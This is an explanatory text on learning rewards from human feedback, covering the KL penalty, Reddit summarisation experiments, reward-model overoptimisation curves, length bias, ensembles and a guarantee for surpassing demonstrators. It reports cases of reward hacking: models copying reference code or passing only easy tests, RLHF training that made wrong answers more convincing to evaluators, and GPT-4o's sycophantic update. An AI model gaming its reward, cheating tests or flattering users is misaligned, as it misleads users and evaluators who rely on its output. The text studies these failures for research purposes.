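
In the third stage, the policy also pays a penalty for moving away from its starting point. For a prompt x and an answer y, the reward is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here r is the reward model's score, π(y|x) is the probability that the current policy produces this answer, π₀(y|x) is the same probability for the starting policy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the current policy is 100 times as likely as the starting policy to produce an answer and β is 0.05, the penalty is 0.05 × log 100, or 0.23. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the current policy's answers is its KL divergence from the starting policy. The penalty keeps the policy's answers close to the kind of text the reward model was trained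 to score.

### Summaries that people preferred to the originals

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) used this method at OpenAI to summarise posts from the discussion site Reddit. The people who wrote the 123,169 posts had also written short summaries of them, which served as the demonstrations. Hired labellers then compared about 65,000 pairs of summaries, choosing the one in each pair that better conveyed the post to someone who could not read it. The researchers trained the labellers, answered their questions in a shared chat room and monitored their choices. On a test set, labellers agreed with researchers 77% of the time, about as often as researchers agreed with each other (73%).

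The policy surpassed its demonstrators by this standard. Labellers preferred the summaries of a feedback-trained model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to the posters' own summaries 61% of the time. A model ten times as large that had only imitated the posters won 43% of its comparisons, below the 50% that a perfect imitator should reach. A feedback-trained model with 6.7 billion parameters won about 70%.

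Some of this advantage came from length. The trained policies wrote longer summaries than the posters did, and a longer summary can cover more of the post. To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a statistical model that predicted each choice from which policies had written the summaries and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. Using this model, they estimated that the larger policy would still win about 65% of the time if the summaries were equally long. Length explained about a third of its lead over an imitating model of the same size.

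Labellers also rated summaries from 1 to 7 for overall quality. They gave a 7 to 45% of the larger model's summaries, compared with 23% of the posters' and 20% of the imitating model's. The larger model improved on the imitating model most in how much of the important information its summaries covered.

The posters' summaries were not a very demanding standard. The posters were casual writers who probably expected many readers to look at the post as well, whereas the labellers judged each summary as a replacement for the post. The policy, unlike the posters, was trained to meet the labellers' standard. Stiennon and colleagues also could not afford to collect an equally expensive set of high-quality demonstrations for comparison, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from learning a reward and how much from thousands of hours of careful human work.

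The skill did transfer to news articles, which the policy had never trained on. The policy summarised them almost as well as a model of the same size that had imitated news summaries. But the reference summaries were again a low standard. Labellers gave them an average of 5.54 out of 7, below the 6.23 they gave to the first three sentences of each article.

### The same method pushed too far

Stiennon and colleagues also trained several policies on an earlier reward model, varying the KL penalty to allow more or less optimisation. A little optimisation improved the summaries. As optimisation increased further, labellers liked the summaries less and less, until the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with their preferences.

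The published examples come from a policy with a KL divergence of about 250 from its starting point, compared with 18 for the final policy of the same size. Its summary of a post by a 28-year-old man who wanted to learn gymnastics began, "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons despite obvious interest???" Its summaries of posts about a broken fridge and a dishonest roommate used nearly the same phrases. They described someone as "stubbornly" doing something, listed the harm, and ended with a plea for help. Stiennon and colleagues note that the summaries still conveyed the rough gist of the posts.

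In a separate test, they found a flaw that may explain the begging. They took summaries from a forum for embarrassing stories, where people don't ask for advice, and added "What should I do?" to the end. Their smaller reward model preferred the version with the pointless question 66% of the time. Many other Reddit posts do ask for advice, so the reward model had probably learned that a closing question is a sign of a good summary. The larger reward model made this mistake only about a quarter of the time.

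Stiennon and colleagues kept the reward model fixed during each round of training but collected feedback in batches between rounds. Their final reward models had therefore learned from comparisons of summaries by earlier trained policies, an advantage over the frozen reward models in the Atari experiments. They were still less accurate on the final policy's summaries. The larger one agreed with labellers on 70% of comparisons between the imitating model's summaries, but on only 62% of those between the final policy's. This drop isn't necessarily a sign of exploitation. Labellers also agreed with each other less often on the final policy's summaries (60%, down from 71%), so those summaries may simply have been harder to rank.

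### A higher approval rate for copying

A year earlier, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019), by several of the same researchers, had reported a much higher approval rate. Labellers preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96% of the time for Reddit posts and 84% of the time for news articles. But the model copied whole sentences from the source 71% of the time on Reddit and 98% of the time on news.

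Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the model copied because copying is an easy way to be accurate and because labellers were told to penalise mistakes but not copying. Under those instructions, copying was a sensible choice rather than a trick. When the researchers checked 30 summaries from each of two datasets, they found 26 and 29 of the copying model's summaries accurate, compared with 8 and 19 from a model that had imitated human summaries. The imitating model often swapped names or merged sentences that did not belong together.

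Accuracy does not explain why the human-written summaries lost so badly. Ziegler and colleagues suspect that some labellers mainly checked whether the text was copied from the source, which is much faster than judging a summary. In support of this, labellers preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human summaries 97% of the time on Reddit and 89% on news, and narrowly preferred them to the trained model's summaries too. They also preferred the copying model to one that copied far less, which had been trained to imitate human summaries before it was trained on feedback.

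Ziegler and colleagues collected online feedback, but it could not prevent the copying, because the labellers rewarded it. Online feedback also made the labellers' errors harder to catch, since bad labels could reach the reward model before anyone noticed a problem. On Reddit summaries, labellers picked the same option out of four as the researchers only 46% of the time, while researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues therefore switched to batches and supervised their labellers closely, which makes their 61% better evidence of good summaries than the earlier 96%.

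### How much of the gain was length?

The Reddit summaries could not grow very long because Stiennon and colleagues wanted them under 48 tokens. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) studied three tasks that allowed longer outputs. WebGPT has questions with long answers that people compared. Stack has technical questions, and users' upvotes determined which answer was better. RLCD has conversations in which a program prompted a model for a good reply and a bad one.

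Singhal and colleagues separated the effect of length from other effects on reward by sorting answers into 20-token length ranges and comparing the average predicted reward before and after training within each range. If training only makes a policy's answers longer, its overall average reward can rise while the average within each range stays the same.

They also trained policies on a reward that ignored the content entirely:

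reward = 1 − | length / L − 1 |

This is highest when the answer has exactly the target length L. The table shows how often judges preferred each trained policy to its starting model.

| Task | Average tokens before and after training | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins with learned reward | Wins with length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
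| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one in all three tasks. Like the constant reward in the D-REX experiments, it shows how much a policy can gain from a reward that contains no information about what people want.

The 2% figure for WebGPT is rough because the answers before and after training hardly overlapped in length, and with a stronger KL penalty it was 15%. The judges were also language models imitating people, and Singhal and colleagues warn that these may favour long answers. But such a preference can't be the whole explanation, because on WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of comparisons, even though those answers were longer than the ones from the length-only policy. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty prevented the policy from padding its answers with repetition,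 so it had to become more descriptive to reach the target.

The training data only slightly favored longer answers. The preferred answer was the longer one in 56% of WebGPT pairs, 60% of Stack pairs and 63% of RLCD pairs. The reward models had a stronger bias, with a correlation of 0.72 between predicted reward and length among answers to the same WebGPT question. Singhal and colleagues found that the reward models had low confidence on most of the comparisons they trained on, and that their confident predictions, including the wrong ones, mostly favored the longer answer.

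Balancing the data by length sometimes helped. On Stack, Singhal and colleagues removed pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often. The resulting policy wrote shorter answers than its starting model, and the judges preferred its answers to the ordinary trained policy's 57% of the time. On WebGPT, balancing lowered the reward model's accuracy from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, the reward model still favoured longer answers almost as strongly as before.

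Writing more is exploitation only if the extra text does not make the answer better. Stiennon and colleagues had a stronger case that their policy had improved, because their labellers were people and the policy still had an advantage after they corrected for length. But their reward model had the same bias toward longer text. When someone improved a summary by shortening it, the larger reward model preferred the new version less than two-thirds of the time, while people preferred it about three-quarters of the time.

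### When people accept wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether training makes a model better at convincing people that its wrong answers are right. This kind of exploitation is harder to notice than garbled or overlong answers. They chose tasks with known correct answers so they could measure human approval and correctness separately.

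In the first task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Wen and colleagues trained it with two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of such arguments and the other to general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots. In the second task, a model wrote short programs. Wen and colleagues had too few human judgements of programs to fit a reward model, so they wrote a rule that imitated how people check code. A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest of its official tests. This rule predicted human judgements almost as well as one person's judgement predicted another's.

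They then hired 35 people to judge the answers and 10 students with programming experience to judge the code. The evaluators had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program, could write and run their own tests, and earned more for correct judgements. They did not know whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted | Wrong judgements overall |
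|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two easiest tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Correctness barely increased in any of the three cases. With the reward model for arguments, evaluators were wrong more than half the time, which is worse than guessing at random between the two possible answers. The figures for accepted wrong answers cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so a change in the difficulty of the remaining mistakes cannot explain why evaluators accepted more wrong answers.

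The trained model's mistakes were harder to find, even though evaluators spent slightly longer on its programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. It made up statistics that sounded relevant, whereas the starting model had sometimes made up nonsense, and it no longer argued for one answer and then switched to the other. Its programs had fewer separate parts and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied on tests instead of reading the code. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 27% of the official ones. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58% of the official tests, but its mistake was easy to see.

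Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on correctness. These models did become more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often, so the problem seems to come from the flawed reward rather than from reinforcement learning in general. But the experiments used fairly small models and strict time limits. Few people can read 5,000 tokens in three minutes, so evaluators often had to trust the model's account of the passage. The study does not show how well experts with unlimited time would have done.

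### Why approval stops being a true reward

In the summary experiments, the reward model predicted which summaries labellers would prefer, and labellers' preferences were also the measure of whether the policy had improved. This is reasonable if labellers can tell a good summary from a bad one, and for a short Reddit post they usually can.

Relying on human approval becomes a problem when answers are hard to check. Suppose a model is right half the time both before and after training, and people accept 70% of its right answers in both cases. If they accept 41% of its wrong answers before training and 65% afterwards, their overall approval rises from 55.5% to 67.5%. Greater accuracy could produce the same increase, so we can't tell from approval alone whether the model improved. Asking more people with the same weaknesses would measure approval more precisely but still wouldn't show whether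 accuracy had changed.

Human approval can still reveal exploits that work only on the reward model. Labellers immediately disliked the garbled Reddit summaries because they did not share the reward model's errors. But if the reward model has learned a weakness that people share, such as trust in confident statistics, exploiting it raises both the predicted reward and human approval.

### User ratings and the flattering GPT-4o

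Something similar happened in a widely used product in April 2025. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning more inclined to tell people what they want to hear. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later.

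OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. According to OpenAI, these ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but they can favour agreeable answers. The company believes the update's changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an account from a few days earlier, similarly attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback.

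The ratings also helped the update pass testing despite the problem. OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and judged it partly by their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns. A model trained to earn good ratings is likely to do well on such a test even if its advice has not improved. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because users liked it.

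OpenAI called this an early assessment and published no experiment that removed only the ratings. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and added newer data, so the ratings are a plausible but unproven cause.

There is independent evidence that people's choices can teach a reward model to favour agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?*, a 2026 paper, summarises work by Sharma and colleagues on preference data from the AI company Anthropic. People were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and optimising answers against reward models fitted to such preferences sometimes made them less truthful. A model that learns to agree for this reason is exploiting the learned reward, because the user usually wants a correct answer.

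It is less certain how much of today's sycophancy comes from learned rewards. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models can be sycophantic before any training on human feedback, although a later test on OpenAI's models did not reproduce this. It also cites a comparison of 17 language models in which training for human preferences increased sycophancy, while larger size and training in reasoning made models more resistant to it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that even when sycophancy grows during RLHF, researchers often can't tell whether the cause is the learned reward, the training algorithm or a combination of the two.

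Sycophancy has persisted after the GPT-4o update. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* cites a study of 11 models, which supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took in 48% of cases.

### Why DeepSeek limited its reward models

One way to avoid these problems is to use a learned reward only where nothing better exists. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this when it trained its reasoning model R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the reward for mathematics, programming and logic tasks came from fixed rules, such as whether the final answer was correct or the program passed its tests. DeepSeek says it avoided neural reward models on these tasks because it had observed that they were susceptible to exploitation during large-scale reinforcement learning, and because retraining them to fix this would have taken a lot of computing power and complicated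 the process.

Trained with the rules, an early version called R1-Zero, which skipped the imitation stage, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on a well-known American mathematics competition, far above the average human competitor's score. DeepSeek had avoided human examples of reasoning because it thought imitating them would limit what the model could discover.

No simple rule can decide whether an essay or a piece of advice is good, so for requests like these DeepSeek used one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety. The helpfulness model learned from 66,000 comparisons made by an earlier DeepSeek model rather than by people. To reduce length bias, DeepSeek kept the preferred and rejected answers at similar lengths. It used these reward models only in the last 400 of the final training stage's 1,700 steps, because it found that training on them for longer could lead the language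 model to exploit them.

In one DeepSeek training run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a set of competitive programming problems, fell. This shows that optimizing a learned reward can damage other abilities. It is weaker evidence that the model exploited the reward in the strict sense, because programming contests do not measure whether an answer to an ordinary question is helpful, and DeepSeek does not report whether people liked the later answers less.

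### Program-checked rewards can fail too

Replacing a reward model with a program does not remove every loophole. *Kevin* (2025) describes training language models to write fast code for graphics processors. Early, smaller models often copied the reference solution they were supposed to improve. When a model cannot solve a problem, a cheating answer may be the only one that earns any reward, so training strongly reinforces it. A more capable model cheated more subtly, by optimising the easy operations and leaving the important ones unchanged. The researchers then added stricter checks, which gave no reward to programs containing the original operations.

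Newer studies still find this kind of exploitation. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), models that had learned to cheat on programming tests also cheated on harder problems outside their training, although less often than on easier ones. *EvilGenie* (2025) found no significant trend over time in how often models exploited programming tests. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones cheated less, but the researchers could not rule out that cheating had moved to harder tasks.

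## When does further optimisation turn a gain into a loss?

Stiennon and colleagues found that optimisation improved their summaries at first but ruined them when taken too far. Measuring the turning point precisely would have required people to judge the output of many policies, so Gao and colleagues used a program as the judge instead.

### A large reward model as the judge

Gao and colleagues defined the true reward as the score from a 6-billion-parameter reward model that OpenAI had trained on human choices. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers to written instructions, always marking the answer it scored higher as the better one. The researchers then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on most of these labels.

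The experimenters optimised a language model against each small reward model, which stayed frozen, and recorded both the small model's score and the gold model's score throughout. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and used one standard deviation of the gold scores as the unit of true reward.

Gao and colleagues compared two ways of optimising: reinforcement learning with PPO and best-of-n sampling. Best-of-n sampling leaves the language model unchanged. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one, so a larger n means stronger optimisation. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the starting policy is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, and they used this bound as the divergence.

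### The two curves

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward followed two simple formulas:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Broadly, α sets how fast the true reward rises at first and β how strongly the curve bends down. Both depend on the reward model and the optimisation method. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still held. The formula for reinforcement learning probably fails very close to the starting policy, because its slope there is infinite.

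Suppose α is 1 and β is 0.25 for best-of-n. The true reward rises to a peak of α²/(4β) = 1 at d = α/(2β) = 2, then falls back to zero at d = α/β = 4.

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | d | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 148 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.00 | 4.00 | 0.00 |

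Ten answers per prompt give 83% of the maximum gain. Using 1,000 overshoots the peak but loses only 5% of that maximum. Losing the whole gain would take 24 million answers per prompt, which would be too expensive to run.

Reinforcement learning is not slowed in this way, because each update starts from the policy that the last one produced. Its KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. PPO also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to reach its peak and to fall from it. When Gao and colleagues plotted the true reward against the predicted reward rather than KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO peaked somewhat higher. The same KL divergence can therefore reflect different amounts of optimisation in different methods.

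### Why the true reward falls

Random error in the reward model is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the predicted reward is the true reward plus an independent error, and the true reward and the error are normally distributed with the same variance. Picking answers with a high predicted reward selects equally for high true reward and for positive error, so an answer that scores 2 above the average is on average only 1 better. The true reward still rises on average as the predicted reward rises.

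Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra text no longer helps. Further optimisation makes more of the policy's answers unlike the training data.

Under reinforcement learning, larger reward models delayed the decline and raised the peak before it, because β shrank smoothly as the number of parameters grew while α stayed nearly the same.

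More data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. With fewer, reward models of every size predicted the gold model's choices barely better than chance. Training on four times as many different comparisons improved the true reward substantially, but going through the same comparisons four times made no difference to it.

The size of the policy had little effect on when further optimisation began to reduce true reward. A policy with 6 billion parameters started out better than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from optimisation, but true reward peaked for both at almost the same KL divergence, with almost the same gap between predicted and true reward. The larger policy was evidently no better at exploiting the reward model. Gao and colleagues tried only these two sizes, and they warn that their curves may not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate a reward model.

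They also used the formula to estimate the benefit of fresh feedback, which had helped in Atari games. If training covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the true reward becomes

R(d) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

The extra term, βd log k, offsets part of the decline. This is a calculation, not an experimental result, and it assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add together.

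### Does a KL penalty help?

Most of these runs had no KL penalty. When Gao and colleagues added one, the policy achieved a higher predicted reward at the same KL divergence but no higher true reward. The true reward depended only on how far the policy had moved. The penalty therefore worked like stopping training early, which avoids the decline without raising the peak. They caution that the result may depend on the training settings.

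*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports a similar outcome with newer models. The experimenters trained an 8-billion-parameter policy against a 14-billion-parameter judge and varied the penalty weight from 0.001 to 0.1. Evaluation by a much larger judge showed similar reward hacking at every weight.

The choice of reference model may matter more than the weight of the penalty. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes periodically replacing the reference with the current policy instead of always using the original model. This gave a higher true reward than a weaker penalty or one that faded during training. The proposed explanation is that the policy stays close to the good region it found in the previous round.

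Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, worked out when a KL penalty is enough in theory. This depends on how often the reward model makes enormous errors. If the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme ones are not very rare, a policy can behave like the starting model nearly all the time and occasionally produce an answer that the reward model wrongly scores extremely high. Its KL divergence is then close to zero and its average predicted reward can be arbitrarily high, but its true reward is no better than the starting model's. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, loosening the penalty raises the true reward without limit.

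The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They searched for text that one of the models would overrate, but the best they found was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13. Doing so would also raise the average reward by less than 0.03. If the reward models of Gao and colleagues were light-tailed too, the decline must come from errors that are not independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues also think independence fails in practice.

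A penalty does not correct the reward model's mistakes, so *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls it a last-resort hedge. The paper also notes that some recent large training runs with rule-based rewards succeeded without a penalty.

### How far to trust a simulated judge

The gold model also makes mistakes. One of the test questions was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers, according to a small reward model, was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. The best of 30,000 was a definition of a pothole, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55, although "A sponge" is the correct answer. The curves average over many questions, which removes much of the noise but not the gold model's consistent errors.

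The gold model and the smaller reward models probably share some errors, because they all started from language models of the GPT-3 family. An output that exploits a shared error counts as a real improvement, so human judges might see a decline before the gold model's scores show one. The design also measures only the gap between a reward model and its labels. It cannot detect a gap between the labels and what people want, such as when human judges approved of a robot hand that only seemed to grasp an object.

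Stiennon and colleagues saw the decline with human labellers, so it does not depend on a simulated judge. *From Curiosity to Caution* (Yu, Wu and Block, 2026) found it with an objective measure, the share of school mathematics problems answered correctly. With a small language model and best-of-n sampling, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% when the reward model chose from 512 answers.

### The same curve without a reward model

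Some newer methods train a language model directly on comparisons. In Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), the reward of an answer is implicit in how much more likely the trained model is to write it than the starting model was. Training fits this reward to the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula. DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, and the model does not generate any answers during training.

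Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, still found the same rise and fall in quality. They trained models of three sizes to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, with seven strengths of KL penalty. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with the posters' own. Quality peaked at a moderate KL divergence and declined beyond it. Models trained with weak penalties often peaked after only a quarter of the training data. The formula for reinforcement learning fitted GPT-4's judgements well, though a curve with the best-of-n shape fitted about equally well.

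The smallest model, with 1 billion parameters, started to decline almost immediately, while the largest, with 6.9 billion, held up better and showed little or no decline under IPO. In these methods the policy also serves as the reward model, so a smaller policy means a smaller reward model. The result therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that policy size hardly matters.

Rafailov and colleagues explain the decline with a small example. There are three possible answers, and the data contain two comparisons between the first and second, with each answer winning once. If the starting model gives these two answers equal probability, a policy that gives each of them 50% fits the data as well as possible. A policy that gives each of them 1% and the third answer 98% fits equally well, even though nobody has judged the third answer. Real comparisons cover a tiny fraction of all possible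 texts, so training can move probability to unjudged answers without fitting the data any worse.

### How much optimisation can the data support?

More comparisons should allow more optimisation, but Gao and colleagues did not find a clean rule for how much. Aouad and colleagues derived one in September 2026. Let M be the number of comparisons, K the KL divergence that the policy may use, σ the standard deviation of the true reward, and p the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. In their model, the gain in true reward over the starting policy is at most

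σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

The best of n random draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ is, on average, at most σ√(2 log n) above the mean. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. If a fraction p of these are relevant to the prompt, the data cannot support a better choice than the best of about 2pM answers. Separately, a policy whose KL divergence from the starting policy is K can gain at most σ√(2K). Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), the data impose the lower limit, and moving further from the starting policy brings no more guaranteed benefit.

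Extra data helps little because the KL divergence it can support grows only logarithmically. Even if every answer were relevant to every prompt, 600 comparisons would support a KL divergence of about 7.1, and 300,000 would support about 13.3. Collecting 500 times as much data would raise the limit on the gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They increased the number of comparisons, M, from 600 to 300,000 and measured the highest true reward that each reward model could reach. A curve proportional to √(log M), plus a constant, explained 97% to 99% of the variation with clean labels and about 95% to 96% with noisy ones. The experiment clearly rules out growth in proportion to M or √M. The evidence favouring √(log M) over log M is much weaker, because log M fitted almost as well in most cases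 and slightly better for the smallest reward model with noisy labels.

The rule gives someone planning a training run a rate of growth but not a budget, because p is hard to measure for real data. The limit also flattens where measured curves often fall, so it does not predict how much damage an overshoot will cause. These experiments selected or reweighted existing answers and did not train policies.

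### Ensembles of reward models

If different reward models make different mistakes, combining several should make each mistake harder to exploit. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds. They combined the scores by taking the mean, the lowest score, or the mean minus a penalty for disagreement. The last two methods are pessimistic because they lower the reward when the models disagree.

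Invented scores for three answers show the difference. The penalty here is half the variance of the five scores.

| Answer | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Bad, fools one model | 1, 1, 1, 1, 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Bad, fools all five | 4, 4, 4, 4, 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Averaging the five reward models' scores ranks an answer that one model overrates above the good answer. The pessimistic rules correct this ranking, but no rule for combining the scores can detect an answer that all five models overrate.

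Coste and colleagues used a gold model as the judge and, in some runs, reversed 25% of its labels to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles' final results were up to about 30% better than those of single reward models with clean labels, and up to about 75% better with noisy ones. Performance did not decline when the ensemble's scores were combined using pessimistic rules, but it still declined with noisy labels when the scores were averaged.

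In reinforcement learning, pessimism alone reduced the decline but did not prevent it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it for the 3,000 steps of training, with almost no loss in performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as strong, which made the final policy noticeably worse.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less hopeful conclusion using human preference data. Coste and colleagues' five reward models all started from the same pretrained language model, so Eisenstein and colleagues also built ensembles whose members were pretrained separately. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n with such an ensemble beat the starting policy 90.0% of the time, compared with 87.3% for an ensemble with shared pretraining and 85.3% for a single reward model. The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same preferences. A second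 judge, not trained on those preferences, detected more overoptimisation in the policies trained by reinforcement learning.

Even in the most diverse ensembles, the reward models shared important errors. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers took the form of a list, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much more from the post. Summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, which made mistakes easier to avoid. All the reward models gave these outputs high scores because they had extrapolated the same patterns in the same direction, far beyond the training data. Disagreement between the models therefore couldn't be used to detect the errors.

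Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, put a number on this problem. If the errors of J judges have an average correlation of ρ, the judges are worth only

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent ones. Four judges in their tests were worth about 1.5, which implies a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only 1.8. The estimate may be too low, because Afrin and Shihab measured errors against another learned judge, and that judge's own mistakes look like errors shared by all the others. They also proved that the judges' scores alone cannot reveal a shared error, so finding one requires outside evidence such as a verified answer.

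In a small test on mathematics problems with known answers, a panel of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges did on average. No elaborate way of combining the scores clearly beat the mean. Eisenstein and colleagues also found little difference between ways of combining scores, with pessimism slightly better only for smaller reward models. The large advantage that Coste and colleagues found for pessimism may therefore be due to their small reward models and noisy labels.

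### Distrusting unfamiliar answers

Yu and colleagues tried a form of pessimism that does not depend on disagreement. In their mathematics experiment, they trained a second network to reproduce the reward model's internal representation of ordinary answers. The network's error is larger for unusual answers, so subtracting it from the predicted reward penalises them. With this correction, accuracy peaked at 82.6% and was still 81.1% with 512 answers to choose from. Without it, accuracy fell to 71.5%.

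The correction worked less well on tasks the second network had not been trained on. On a set of difficult reasoning questions, accuracy fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7% with the reward model alone, and only to 11.0% with the correction. Ignoring the reward model and choosing the most ordinary answer gave 22.1%, so the reward model did harm on these questions even with the correction.

The worst-case rule can also work without a separate reward model. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies it to DPO by treating each of several trained policies as an estimate of the true reward and using the lowest estimate.

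Pessimism makes it harder for an agent to surpass its demonstrator, because a penalty on unfamiliar answers lowers the reward both for answers that exploit the reward model and for answers that are better than anything in the training data. T-REX beat its demonstrators in Breakout by seeking out screens with more broken bricks than any in the recordings, and such a penalty discourages this kind of behaviour.

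## Under what conditions is a learner guaranteed to beat its demonstrator?

An agent is certain to surpass its demonstrator if the demonstrator falls short of the best possible return by more than the agent could lose through its own imperfections and the errors in its learned reward. This theorem comes from the paper on D-REX, the method that ranks recordings by added noise.

### The theorem and its proof

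Brown and colleagues write the learned reward as a weighted sum of features. A feature is a number computed from the state, such as the speed of a car, or something less readable, such as the output of one unit in a neural network. If φ(s) lists the features of state s and w lists their weights, the learned reward is R̂(s) = w · φ(s). The absolute values of the weights add up to at most 1. The true reward is R(s) = R̂(s) + ε(s), where ε(s) is the error in that state. The agent is certain to surpass the demonstrator if

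J(best) − J(demo) > ε_Φ + 2‖ε‖∞ / (1 − γ)

- J(best) is the true return of the best possible policy and J(demo) is the average true return of the demonstrations, so the left side is the demonstrator's shortfall.
- ε_Φ measures how differently the agent and the best policy behave. Each policy has a discounted total for every feature, and ε_Φ is the largest difference between the two policies in any of these totals.
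- ‖ε‖∞ is the largest absolute error of the learned reward in any state.
- 1/(1 − γ) is the sum 1 + γ + γ² + …, which is 100 when γ is 0.99.

The proof limits how far the agent can fall below the best policy. Let Φ(π) be the feature totals of a policy π and E(π) its discounted total of errors. Since the true reward is the learned reward plus the error,

J(best) − J(agent) = w · [Φ(best) − Φ(agent)] + [E(best) − E(agent)]

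The term with the weights is at most ε_Φ, because the weights add up to at most 1. Each error total is at most ‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ) in absolute value, so the two totals differ by at most 2‖ε‖∞/(1 − γ). If the sum of these two bounds is smaller than the demonstrator's shortfall, the agent must perform closer to the best policy than the demonstrator does.

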